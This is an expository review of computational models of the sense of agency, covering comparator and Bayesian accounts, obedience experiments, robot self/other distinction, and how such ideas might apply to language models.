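# Computational models of the sense of agency, and how AI agents attribute actions and outcomes to themselves

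## What the sense of agency is, and what orders do to it

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it closely for about two decades, partly because it can fail. Some people with psychosis experience their movements or thoughts as the work of an outside force, and some patients with damage to the medial frontal part of the brain find a hand moving towards nearby objects without feeling that they moved it. Roboticists have since built machines that separate the effects of their own movements from other events, and *Synthetic agency* (Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi, 2019) argued that artificial intelligence already had the tools to model the same ability more fully. Language models raise the further question of whether a system that writes and acts on request represents the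 results as its own, and whether it does so less when someone has told it exactly what to do, as people seem to when they follow orders.

The sense of agency is the sense that an outcome is one's own doing, which is different from actually causing it. Someone who opens a window in a stuffy room causes a draught, and she may also sense that the draught is her doing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people sometimes feel they did things they did not do, and sometimes do things without feeling that they were behind the outcome. If the air conditioning happens to start just as she touches the latch, she may credit herself with cooling she had no part in. Feeling responsible is different again. If the draught blows a colleague's papers off his desk, she can know that she caused it and still feel no blame, because he had asked her to open the window.

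Some definitions in this field combine registering an action as one's own with being responsible for it. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, for example, cites a definition of the sense of agency as the feeling that we are "the authors (and thus potentially responsible)" of our actions. Research on orders has to separate the two, because a person who says she felt less responsible may be describing what she registered or making an excuse. For a machine, "sense of agency" can safely refer only to the registering, without implying any experience.

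The sense of agency has two levels. The feeling of agency is an automatic, low-level signal of having caused something, and it mostly stays in the background while a person acts. The judgment of agency is the explicit conclusion "I did that", which draws on the feeling but also on beliefs, context and what other people were doing at the time. According to Legaspi and colleagues, only the judgment requires a concept of self and other.

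Researchers measure the judgment of agency by asking people for it. In *How aging shapes our sense of agency*, Mariano, Kuster and colleagues (2024) had 30 younger and 30 older adults press a button that lit a bulb after a short delay, then rate from 1 to 5 how far they had caused the light to come on. At the shortest delay, 0.2 seconds, the younger group's average rating was 4.56 when they pressed the button themselves and 2.16 when an experimenter pressed their finger onto it. The feeling of agency is harder to measure, because people who are asked about it answer with a judgment. Researchers instead infer it from small distortions in perception.

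"Ownership" can refer to the body or to an action. It often means ownership of the body, the experience that this hand is mine. A participant whose finger someone else pushes down still owns the finger in that sense, but she is not the author of the movement. Ownership of an action means authorship, and it is reduced when someone represents an action or its outcome as less their own even though they caused it. Only this second sense applies to a system without a body.

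### Prediction or inference

The comparator model, one of the two most influential explanations of the sense of agency, grew out of the question of why the world seems to stand still even though the image on the retina shifts whenever the eyes move. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its commands to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, and cancels the predicted shift before it reaches awareness.

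When a person decides to press a key that sounds a tone, motor areas of the brain send a command to the finger. At the same time, a copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which has learned to predict the sensory results of actions. Here it predicts pressure on the fingertip, then a tone a quarter of a second later. A comparator computes the difference between this prediction and the actual sensory input. If there is no difference, the brain registers the tone as self-caused. A late or different tone produces a mismatch, and the sense of agency weakens or disappears.

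The comparison has uses besides agency. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* lists rapidly correcting a movement already under way and damping the sensations that the movement produces. Damping is the usual explanation for why people cannot tickle themselves. Dutta (2025), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, notes that a person's own touch can feel more ticklish when an unexpected delay disrupts the prediction.

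But the comparator's output is zero exactly when agency is complete, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science asks how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. Someone who bakes a soufflé wants to taste it, and still does even though the taste was predictable. People also seem to infer what they did afterward, using the same reasoning they apply to any other event, and the comparator model doesn't account for this.

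On the rival view, the sense of agency comes from this inference. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argued that people experience an act as willed when they interpret a thought of their own as its cause, which they do when the thought came before the act, fitted it, and no other cause was apparent. In one experiment, people who were led to think about an action just before it occurred could come to believe they had intentionally caused it, when someone else had in fact forced it on them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes the opposite error in a patient, awake during brain stimulation, whose hand made a movement that looked voluntary. When asked what had happened, the patient said, "I didn't do that, you did that." The patient had not thought of moving beforehand and so, on this theory, had nothing from which to infer a will.

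Legaspi and colleagues give a more everyday example. A boy fires a toy gun and misses, but the target falls over anyway. He will have little sense of having knocked it down if other children were shooting too, but if he was alone, he will conclude that he did it.

### Intentional binding

The standard indirect measure of the feeling of agency is intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its outcome as closer together in time than they were. In the original procedure, from 2002, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been at the press or, in other blocks of trials, at the tone. They placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than when either occurred alone. This compression did not appear when the movement was passive. In many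 later experiments, researchers instead ask participants to estimate the gap in milliseconds, and treat a longer estimate as a sign of less agency.

Researchers have also used binding to test the two theories against each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2008 experiment by Moore and Haggard that varied how likely a tone was to follow a key press. When the tone was very likely, the perceived time of the press shifted even on trials without a tone, which only a prediction can explain. When the tone was less likely, the perceived time shifted only if the tone came, so the tone must have altered the perception of a press that was already over. Both processes therefore seem to occur. Most recent accounts treat agency as a weighted combination of cues, with more weight on the more reliable ones, and Bayesian models define these weights mathematically.

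Researchers disagree about what binding measures. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 75 studies and treats binding as a reliable measure of agency that increases with how voluntary the action is. But *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) found no more compression for voluntary than for passive movements once the events were equally predictable. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) found equal binding in virtual reality with and without an intentional action, but *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) failed to reproduce that result. A binding result is better evidence of agency when another measure changes with it.

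### Harm by choice and harm by order

Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used binding to test whether people who say they were "only obeying orders" are describing something real. Female students worked in pairs, taking turns as agent and victim. In the free condition, the agent chose on each of 60 trials whether to earn five pence by harming the victim, while the experimenter looked away. The harm was losing the same sum in one group and a painful electric shock in the other. In the ordered condition, the experimenter stood beside the agent and told her what to do on each trial. Every key press produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. Estimates averaged 370 milliseconds in the free condition and 437 in the ordered one. In a second experiment, with 20 participants and only shocks,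 they averaged 366 and 424.5 milliseconds. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the tone, which was about a quarter smaller under orders. Asked afterwards how responsible they had felt, participants in this experiment reported 87 per cent for the free condition and 35 per cent for the ordered one.

The indirect measure, the brain response and the explicit ratings all changed in the same direction. Caspar and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the agent caused harm on a given trial, and they attributed it to the context of receiving orders rather than to the content of any one order.

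The comparator model alone does not easily explain this. The tone was equally predictable in every condition, and the agent sent a command to her own finger whether or not someone had told her which key to press, so the forward model should have predicted equally well in both cases. The explanation has to include the act of choosing. Legaspi and colleagues review one proposal, that the brain treats the ease of selecting an action as an early sign of agency. Wegner and Wheatley's theory offers another explanation, since an order is a visible alternative to one's own thought as the cause of the act. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

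Caspar and colleagues go further and suggest that people under orders experience their actions as closer to passive movements. The evidence for that is mixed. Interval estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition where the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down, but with samples of this size, that is weak evidence that the two conditions are the same. Responsibility ratings did differ, at 35 per cent under orders and 18 per cent for the pushed finger. The brain response to the tone was smaller under orders than for the pushed finger, so passivity alone cannot explain that result.

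The design also changed several things at once. The ordered condition removed the choice, but it also added an authority figure standing next to the agent, and in the first experiment it always came after the free condition. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) repeated the money version online, with a recorded voice giving the orders, a sham victim who never got a turn to retaliate, and the order of the two blocks varied between participants. The difference between conditions fell from 67 milliseconds to about 21 (370 under orders, 348 when free), and it did not depend on which block came first. The direction of the effect therefore does not seem to require an experimenter in the room, but the drop in its size is hard to interpret, because the online setting was noisier and nobody checked whether participants believed in the victim.

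Other results complicate this account. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) had volunteers play commander, agent and victim, and found a reduced sense of agency in both commanders and agents under orders, so the agency that the subordinate loses does not simply pass to the superior. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared civilians with military officer cadets, and its binding results suggested less agency when people disobeyed an instruction than when they obeyed it. Disobedience should have increased agency if freedom from orders were all that mattered. Perhaps the conflict between the order and the person's own intention lowers the measure when people disobey.

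Two terms help separate these factors. An action is instructed if someone else specified what to do, with or without pressure, and self-initiated if the agent chose it from open alternatives without being told which to choose.

### What a language model is made of

A functional analogue of the human effect would be a state in a machine that plays the same causal role, whether or not the machine feels it. Looking for one in a language model requires a few terms.

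A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program uses those probabilities to pick one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. For every token, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with each input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record activations, much as neuroscientists record from a brain, and can alter them to see how the output changes. These methods are useful here because a model's answer to "did you write that?" is at most a judgment of agency. Anything like the feeling of agency would have to show up in the activations, or in behaviour that does not depend on the question.

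A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it will continue a sermon or a shopping list in whatever voice the text began. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, typically with example conversations and rewards for better answers. The model does not consistently write as one character that uses "I" until after this stage, and some of its statements about itself may be a manner of speaking it learned there.

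A conversation with an assistant is a single sequence of tokens. Special markers divide it into turns, and normally a person writes the user's turns while the model generates the assistant's. A request in the user's turn is the closest equivalent to the experimenter's order. An assistant seldom does anything without a request, so the contrast between instructed and self-initiated action is usually a difference in how much the request lets the assistant decide, as between "write a poem about rain" and "write a poem about anything you like".

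Whoever runs the model can often also write the start of the assistant's turn and have the model continue from there. This is called prefill, and it resembles the experimenter pushing the participant's finger. The participant has sent no motor command, so she has no efference copy to compare with what she feels. Prefilled tokens are identical to those the model would have produced by writing the same words, and nothing in the sequence marks them as foreign. The model could detect the intrusion only if its activations held some comparable trace of what it had been about to write.

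## Formal models of how an agent infers that it caused something

At the centre of the comparator model is a subtraction. Write *s* for the actual sensory input and *f*(*x*, *u*) for the forward model's prediction, given the motor command *u* and the current state *x* of the body and its surroundings. Some effects vary more than others, so the difference only means something relative to *σ*, the spread (standard deviation) that the agent expects in effects of this kind:

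*z* = (*s* − *f*(*x*, *u*)) / *σ*

The further *z* is from zero in either direction, the weaker the sense of agency.

Suppose pressing a button sounds a tone, and the agent has learned to expect the tone 250 milliseconds after the press, with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. A tone at 300 milliseconds gives *z* = 1, which is within the ordinary range. A tone at 400 milliseconds gives *z* = 3, and a tone the agent caused would come at least that late only about once in 740 presses.

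The equation has no term for the source of the command, so an ordered press and a chosen one give the same *z*. The bare comparator therefore cannot produce the drop in agency that Caspar and colleagues measured under orders. Assuming that people pay less attention when they obey, and so predict less precisely, would increase the predicted agency, because a less precise prediction means a larger *σ* and a smaller *z*.

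### Two explanations for one effect

The equation also omits other possible causes. A tone that comes on time should be weaker evidence of agency if three other people are pressing similar buttons. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, in *A match does not make a sense* (2019), make the more basic objection that a match shows only that two signals were equal, while a sense of agency requires a system to represent its action as the cause of the event. They had infants and robots in mind, since nobody can assume that either has the other mental abilities an adult could use to make that connection.

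Bayesian models put the cause in explicitly. The agent considers two hypotheses, "I caused it" and "something else did". It asks how probable each one makes a tone at time *t*, and weights the answers by how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. If *p* is the prior probability of "I caused it", then

P(self | *t*) = *p* · P(*t* | self) / [*p* · P(*t* | self) + (1 − *p*) · P(*t* | other)]

In the button example, P(*t* | self) is a bell curve centred on 250 milliseconds. Suppose other causes are equally likely to sound the tone at any moment in the second after the press, so that P(*t* | other) is 0.001 per millisecond. At 300 milliseconds the bell curve has a height of 0.00484. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that the agent caused the tone is 0.00484 / (0.00484 + 0.001), or about 0.83. At 400 milliseconds the curve has fallen to 0.00009 and the probability is about 0.08. The table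 also shows results for a lower prior and a vaguer prediction.

| Tone arrives at | Prior 0.5, spread 50 ms | Prior 0.2, spread 50 ms | Prior 0.5, spread 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 300 ms | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 400 ms | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A vaguer prediction now lowers agency for tones that come on time, as it should, and raises agency for late tones, because it makes them less surprising. The lower prior reduces agency at every delay. At 300 milliseconds, the probability falls from 0.83 to 0.55, even though the tone, the prediction and *z* are unchanged.

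Being told what to do could therefore weaken a person's prior expectation that she caused what follows. If so, orders should affect her judgment most when the timing leaves the cause unclear, and hardly at all when a tone comes so late that she would not attribute it to herself anyway.

But an ideal reasoner would have no grounds for lowering this prior, because an ordered key press causes the tone just as reliably as a chosen one. The order changes only who picked the key. Either people are making a mistake, or they are weighing a different pair of hypotheses, such as "I brought this about" and "the experimenter brought this about through me". The formula works for that pair too, but a modeler would have to specify what evidence distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the timing of the tone does not.

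### Agency as confidence in the cause

The button example assumed that the agent knew exactly when it pressed the button and when the tone came. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) drops that assumption, which lets it explain intentional binding. It adapts a model of the ventriloquism effect, in which a voice seems to come from a puppet's mouth because the brain infers a single source for what it sees and hears.

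In their model, signals about the action and the outcome arrive at times *τ*A and *τ*O, blurred by noise with spreads *σ*A and *σ*O. If the action caused the outcome, the agent expects a delay of *μ* between them, give or take a small spread *σ*AO. If it did not, every pair of times is equally likely. The agent settles on whichever combination of action time, outcome time and cause is most probable given the signals. When that combination includes "I caused it", the agent shifts both perceived times towards the expected delay:

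perceived action time = *τ*A + (*σ*A² / *σ*tot²) · (*τ*O − *τ*A − *μ*)

perceived outcome time = *τ*O − (*σ*O² / *σ*tot²) · (*τ*O − *τ*A − *μ*)

Here *σ*tot² is the sum of the three squared spreads, so the time of the noisier signal shifts further. When the agent concludes that the two events were unrelated, it does not adjust either time.

Legaspi and Toyoizumi took the noise and the sensory delays from the original binding experiment of 2002, and set the expected gap *μ* to 230 milliseconds. People registered a voluntary press 6 milliseconds late and the tone 15 milliseconds late, so with a true gap of 250 milliseconds the signals were on average 259 milliseconds apart, 29 more than expected. On such a trial the equations produce binding by moving the press about 13 milliseconds later and the tone about 16 milliseconds earlier.

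The same experiment had a condition in which a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the participant's hand twitch. Participants registered the twitch 83 milliseconds late, so the signals were only 182 milliseconds apart. The model lengthens this gap, and participants did perceive it as longer than it was. When the magnet clicked without moving the hand, the signals were 233 milliseconds apart and the gap needed almost no correction.

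So a single expected delay explains both the compression and the stretching, and intention plays no direct part. Legaspi and Toyoizumi gave the press and the twitch the same causal prior, 0.9. They predict that even an unintended movement would produce a strong sense of agency if the person could perceive it precisely enough.

Legaspi and Toyoizumi identify the sense of agency with the agent's confidence in the causal estimate, which is the height of the probability peak under "I caused it". This confidence is high when the timing fits the expected delay, the causal prior is strong and both signals are precise. Unlike the 0.83 in the button example, it can be high only if the agent is also sure when the two events happened. They propose it as a model of the feeling of agency. The judgment of agency comes from comparing this peak with the peak under "something else caused it".

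Legaspi and Toyoizumi applied the model to an experiment by Wolpe and colleagues, who played the tone against background noise. The harder the tone was to hear, the further its perceived time moved towards the press. The model reproduces this shift because noise increases *σ*O and tends to make the tone register later, leaving more to correct. But confidence in the cause falls as the noise rises. If the model is right, noise can strengthen binding while weakening the sense of agency, and a difference in binding between ordered and free actions might partly reflect how precisely people perceived the events.

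The model fits these experiments only loosely, because Legaspi and Toyoizumi reproduced average results and chose the causal prior separately for each condition (0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 as the tone became harder to hear). *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) was the first study to fit the model to individual people. In an online experiment, 76 participants pressed a key and heard a tone after 0, 250 or 500 milliseconds, and Tanaka compared twelve models of their time estimates. Some version of Bayesian causal inference was best for 56 of them. No participant was best described by a model in which people merge the two events regardless of timing. A model in which people sometimes report the wrong event was best for another 15, which is a problem for studies that use the clock method.

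Legaspi and Toyoizumi's original rule, which picks the single most probable combination, best described only 11 of the 56. Probability matching best described 22. Under this rule, someone who thinks it 70 per cent likely that she caused the tone treats it as hers on 70 per cent of such trials. When Tanaka fitted the original model, the causal prior averaged about 0.5 and the expected delay about 96 milliseconds. People seem to expect their actions to have effects almost at once, and binding appeared even when the tone came with no delay.

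This casts doubt on the explanation of the twitch, because if people expect a delay of 96 milliseconds, signals 182 milliseconds apart should be pulled together rather than pushed apart. The explanation may still hold. Tanaka notes that people who experience the same 250-millisecond delay on every trial could learn to expect it, but his experiment included no involuntary movements, so it could not test the explanation.

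In this model, being ordered to act could change either the causal prior or the noise in the signals, and data from single trials might show which. Legaspi and Toyoizumi predict that time estimates will form two clusters, one from trials where the person inferred that her action caused the outcome and shifted the times, and one from trials where she did not. An order that lowered the prior would move trials from the first cluster to the second. The experiments on orders used averages, which cannot distinguish this from slightly weaker binding on every trial.

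### Weighing several cues

Timing is only one kind of evidence. In 2008 Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen proposed that people combine many cues to agency, including motor predictions, sensory feedback, background beliefs and what others are doing. As Legaspi and colleagues point out, their account left open how the brain decides what each cue is worth. *Weighting models and weighting factors* (2012), a defence of the proposal, suggests that each cue counts according to its reliability in the situation. With two cues, *c*1 and *c*2, the standard rule is

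agency = *w*1 · *c*1 + *w*2 · *c*2, where *w*1 = (1/*σ*1²) / (1/*σ*1² + 1/*σ*2²) and *w*2 = 1 − *w*1

Suppose the motor cue has a spread of 1 and the cue from the social situation has a spread of 2. The motor cue then gets a weight of 0.8 and the social cue 0.2. When someone acts freely, both cues might indicate with a strength of 0.9 that she caused the outcome, so their weighted average is also 0.9. If she is following an order, the motor cue stays at 0.9 but the social cue might fall to 0.3, which lowers the average to 0.78. If her movements also become harder to sense, so that the motor cue's spread rises to 2, the cues get equal weight and the average falls to 0.60.

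This suggests how an order could reduce the sense of agency, since being told what to do is itself a social cue. It also predicts that orders should reduce the sense of agency more when people have poor information about their own movements. An order might instead change the weights given to the cues, for instance by drawing attention from the movement to the person giving instructions. But a change of weights alone can reduce the sense of agency only if the cues already disagree, because a weighted average of equal values is the same whatever the weights.

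The main weakness of the approach is that it can fit almost any result if the theorist can add a cue or adjust a weight afterwards. The cues' reliabilities constrain the model only when someone measures them separately. Moore and Fletcher, who also argued for Bayesian integration of agency cues, acknowledged that the evidence for it was indirect. Legaspi and Toyoizumi proposed their model partly in response to Moore and Fletcher.

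### How easily the action was chosen

The models described so far rely mainly on evidence about the movement and its effect. Another proposal uses evidence from before the movement: the brain treats how easily an action is selected as an early sign of agency. This implies that people should feel more agency over free choices than over instructed or coerced ones, and less when a competing intention interferes.

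Legaspi and colleagues suggest measuring this ease, which they call fluency, by the entropy of the action probabilities. If the agent would take action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Two keys with equal probability give an entropy of 1 bit. If one key has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 it is 0.08. Low entropy means that one action stands out, so selection is fluent. Many AI systems use a softmax function to turn the values of the options into probabilities. A higher temperature setting spreads the probabilities more evenly, which lowers fluency.

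This measure gives the wrong result for orders. A person who means to obey has a probability near 1 of pressing the key she was told to press. Her entropy is close to zero and her selection is as fluent as it can be, so by this measure she should feel more agency than someone who has to decide for herself. Legaspi and colleagues also mention counting the available alternatives, and report findings that agency rises when more actions lead to the same outcome. Counting alternatives does favour free choice, but having more options can make choosing harder. Language models also pick each token from a softmax distribution, so entropy is easy to compute for them, but it has the same problem.

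One repair would be to combine the order with the person's own preferences. Suppose she would spare the other participant with a probability of 0.9, and the order favours harm with the same probability. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives 0.5 for each key, which is the maximum entropy of 1 bit. If she and the experimenter want the same thing, the probabilities become about 0.99 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to 0.1 bits.

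Agency would then drop only under unwelcome orders. Caspar and colleagues found no evidence that causing harm on a given trial made a difference, which counts against this as the whole explanation. Their result is not decisive, because a participant who wanted the money may have disliked the order to spare her partner rather than the order to harm.

### Commands without comparison

Some critics of the comparator model want to drop the comparison altogether. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, distinguish narrow agency, the sense of moving one's own body, from broad agency, the sense of controlling events outside it. Researchers first applied the comparator to sensations from the body's own movements and later extended it to tones and lights. Someone who turns a car key expects the engine to hum because of what she knows about cars, since a copy of the command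 to her wrist contains no information about engines.

Christensen and Grünbaum think that a simpler explanation is enough even for movements. The motor command may be sufficient to produce the sense of having moved, with prediction errors at most modifying it. They tried to create an illusion to test whether a match between prediction and feedback produces the sense of agency. If it does, then when a machine moves a person's finger just as she had prepared to move it, she should sometimes feel that she moved it herself.

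In the first experiment, nine people had to lift a finger at a green light and keep still at a yellow one, while a mechanical hand lifted the finger on half of the trials. Across roughly 720 yellow lights, participants claimed only 11 times to have made a movement that the muscle recordings did not show, and in most of those cases the machine had not moved the finger. In the second experiment, a late signal sometimes told the 14 participants to move a different finger from the one they had prepared, and the machine then moved the prepared one. They did not mistake its movement for their own.

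Christensen and Grünbaum concede that these null results are weak evidence. The machine followed a fixed schedule, so it may not have moved when a participant's brain predicted. In the second experiment, the signal changed so often that participants may have stopped preparing the first movement.

Defenders of the comparator have answered related criticisms. Carruthers (2010), in *The case for the comparator model*, defended it as an explanation of both agency and its breakdowns. A more recent review, *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, cites many experiments in which delaying or distorting feedback reliably reduces agency. These experiments are good evidence that prediction plays some role in broad agency. They do not answer Christensen and Grünbaum's argument about movements, because the experimenters mostly altered a sound or an event on a screen. But Christensen and Grünbaum's alternative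 handles orders no better than the comparator does, because a person who obeys an order still sends the command to her own finger, and the motor signal is fully present.

*Agency and Anxiety* replies to Grünbaum's critique by arguing that some comparator models already contain an intention, which the system checks against the efference copy or the feedback. Dutta describes a version by Frith and colleagues in which one comparator compares predicted with actual feedback and produces the feeling of agency, while a second compares the person's goal with the actual result and produces the judgment of agency. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* goes further and argues from its own results that the comparison with the goal is enough to produce the sense of agency.

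An order supplies a goal, but comparing the result with that goal does not explain why obeying would reduce the sense of agency. A person who obeys adopts the experimenter's goal for as long as it takes to press the key, so the result fits the goal and her sense of agency should again be complete. To account for a reduction, the model needs either a goal that she holds only half-heartedly or a record of who set it. An order she fully agrees with would tell these explanations apart. Her sense of agency should recover if half-heartedness caused the reduction, and stay low if the cause was that someone else set the goal.

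## Robots that tell their own effects from other events

The comparator has a practical use in robots. A robot's arm passes in front of its camera and its motors make noise near its microphones, so its software has to work out which changes in the sensor readings come from its own movements. In 2019, Legaspi and colleagues reviewed attempts to build a sense of agency into machines and found few working systems. Most came from developmental robotics, where robots learn about their bodies by moving, roughly as infants do.

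The learning usually starts with motor babbling, in which the robot moves at random and records its joint angles and sensor readings. A neural network, called a forward model, learns from these recordings to predict what a given movement will produce. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey of this work, describes forward models that learned from babbling to predict what a robot sees, feels and hears.

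### Prediction error in a camera image

In *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency*, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner had NAO, a small humanoid robot, move its left arm in front of a blue screen. They sent 500 random commands to four joints in the arm and collected 23,945 training examples. From the four joint angles and four numbers describing the movement, the network predicted the 128-by-128-pixel image that the camera would record next. The prediction error was the average difference per pixel between the predicted image and the real one.

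In the test, the robot made each of 20 new movements twice, once alone and once while something else, such as a person's hand, moved in view. The error was higher with the outside movement in all 20 trials, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. In the other two, the arm was so close to the camera that it hid the outside movement for more than half of the frames. The error averaged about 15 when the robot moved alone and 27 when something else moved too. A cut-off of 20.8 would have sorted 39 of the 40 recordings correctly, but that number could only be chosen after seeing the results.

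This is good evidence that the error reveals outside movement, but the error does not show who moved the arm. Lang and colleagues call the second set of inputs the motor command, but in training they calculated it from the change in measured joint angles between consecutive frames. If someone had lifted the robot's arm, the angles would have changed in the same way and the predicted image would still have matched the real one. By this measure, a participant would have complete agency over a finger movement even if the experimenter pushed the finger down.

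### Removing the robot's own noise

A robot can also use its predictions to filter out its own effects, which resembles the damping of self-produced sensation that keeps people from tickling themselves. In a second experiment, Lang and colleagues trained a network to predict which pixels the robot's arm would cover. They replaced those pixels with stored background so that a ball behind the arm could stay visible in the image.

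The same idea works for sound. A robot's motors make noise as it moves, called ego-noise, which interferes with what its microphones are meant to pick up. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which a forward model predicted this noise from joint and motor information so that the robot's software could suppress it. Suppression worked better when the robot itself was moving. When it stood still and listened to a simulated robot in motion, its joint and motor information did not match what it heard, so the prediction errors grew and more of the noise remained.

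The filter works well when the prediction is accurate, which happens when the robot itself is moving. The system therefore doesn't need to classify the noise as the robot's own, which makes it closer to the feeling of agency than to the judgment of agency.

Designers build the subtraction into such a filter, but this may not be necessary. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2021) offers a computational explanation of how a system could learn to damp the sensations it produces. When sensations from the body and from outside vary together, a single hidden cause, the self, explains them better than two separate causes, so a network can learn to process self-produced sensations differently.

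A robot may also cope with noise it causes in its own sensors without predicting that noise. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) argues this using a simulated robot whose light sensor registers the light plus interference from the robot's motor activity. If that is right, succeeding at a task despite this noise does not by itself show that a robot has a forward model, let alone anything like a sense of agency.

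### A second comparator

A robot's prediction can match what it senses even when the robot didn't cause the event. This can happen by chance, as when another robot's hand is where the first robot expected to see its own. It can also happen because the forward model has learned to predict the other robot. A network that trains on whatever moves in front of the camera can learn the rhythm of a neighbour that waves in time with it, and then predict the neighbour's waving with low error.

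Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, added a second comparator to deal with this. Partly in response to critics such as Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, they added the detection of contingency, meaning that the effect depends on the action. Their robot, TIAGo, which has a seven-joint arm and a camera in its head, waved while facing a mirror, another robot or a person.

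The first comparator is a small network that uses the angles of the arm's joints to predict where the moving hand should appear in the image. The second is a classifier that had already learned how the view changes when the robot waves in front of its own camera. It uses the state and speed of the joints and a summary of the directions of motion in the image to estimate the probability that the robot produced the movement. Its training examples included random noise and moments when the robot kept still.

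The program adds up the evidence from both, frame by frame. Leaving out a term that depends only on the expected spread, each frame changes the total *L* by

Δ*L* = −½ (*z*ₓ² + *z*ᵧ²) + ln *p*(contingent)

Here *z*ₓ and *z*ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical prediction errors, each divided by the expected spread, as in the basic comparator. A hand that appears three spreads to the left of its predicted position receives a penalty of 4.5 points. If the classifier gives a frame a contingency probability of 0.9, the penalty is only 0.1 points, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. The program converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 and smooths it, so a single chance match cannot determine the result.

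The classifier also controls what the first network learns from. When predictions fail badly, as they did when TIAGo first faced the mirror, the robot collects new examples but keeps only those the classifier labels as contingent. If there are none, it learns nothing new and does not recognise what it sees as itself. It also does not recognise itself if it learns a relation that then predicts poorly. The score rises only when the new predictions are accurate, which took about ten seconds of learning in front of the mirror.

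Lanillos and colleagues tested TIAGo ten times in each of ten positions in front of the mirror, and it classified the reflection as itself every time. They ran another 100 trials with a similar robot opposite it, making the same waves. Both robots paused for random periods between waves, so their movements fell out of sync, and TIAGo never identified the other robot as itself. It also never identified a person as itself when the person tried to copy its movements, because even small delays lowered the score.

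Lanillos and colleagues expect the robot to accept a perfectly synchronised partner as itself. They point out that people also feel agency over an arm that always moves as they command their own to move. They did not test either comparator alone, so the results do not show how much the second one contributed. The random pauses must have helped a good deal, because they left the other robot out of step with TIAGo and hard to predict from TIAGo's own joints.

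The second comparator still falls short of what the critics wanted. Unlike the Bayesian models, it does not explicitly consider the hypothesis that something else caused the movement, so a high score means only that the movement fits the robot's actions well. Legaspi and colleagues had asked for a system that could work out what disrupted its agency by considering what would have happened if it had acted differently. A robot that could do this might detect a perfect imitator by considering whether the hand opposite would have moved if its own arm had stayed still.

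During the trials, TIAGo's estimate of its own arm's position sometimes shifted towards the other agent's hand. Because the robot's program reduces prediction error partly by moving the arm, this had the side effect of producing movements that looked like imitation.

### Agency as a running estimate

In *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, Kahl and Kopp (2018) used a simulation rather than a physical robot. Their model used the same components to write digits and to recognise digits that others wrote, which raises the problem of telling its own writing from someone else's. It learned from ten recordings of one person writing each digit. The top level represents groups of similar writing movements, the middle level represents sequences of strokes, and the lowest levels handle vision and pen movement. Each level predicts what the level below it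 should register.

The model uses free energy, a measure of how badly the evidence fits the prediction and how uncertain the evidence is. If *Q* is the set of probabilities that a level predicted and *P* the set that the incoming evidence supports, the formula for free energy during writing simplifies to

*F* = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *Q*ᵢ

Suppose the model is choosing between two stroke sequences and predicts the first with a probability of 0.9. *F* is 0.33 if the evidence also favours the first with a probability of 0.9, and 2.08 if it favours the second with that probability.

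The agency estimate *a* then moves towards *m*, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the strokes and their timing match the intended sequence:

*a*(new) = *a*(old) + *K* · (*m* − *a*(old)), where *K* = *F* / (*F* + *π*)

The precision *π* represents how reliable the predictions are. With *π* set to 1 and an estimate of 0.5, a good match (*m* = 0.9, *F* = 0.33) raises the estimate to 0.60, while a bad match (*m* = 0.1, *F* = 2.08) lowers it to 0.23, so the estimate of agency falls faster than it rises.

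Low free energy goes with high agency in this model, but the connection is indirect. The match raises the agency estimate, while free energy sets how fast the estimate changes. Kahl and Kopp write that accurate predictions speed up the accumulation of agency, but in their equation, higher free energy speeds it up if precision stays the same.

When the model wrote a 9 and saw a 9, the agency estimate rose quickly to a high level, despite a brief surge in free energy when the pen moved in a way the model had not predicted. When it wrote a 1 but saw someone else's 3, the estimate stayed at about 0.2 rather than zero, probably because the two digits begin with similar strokes.

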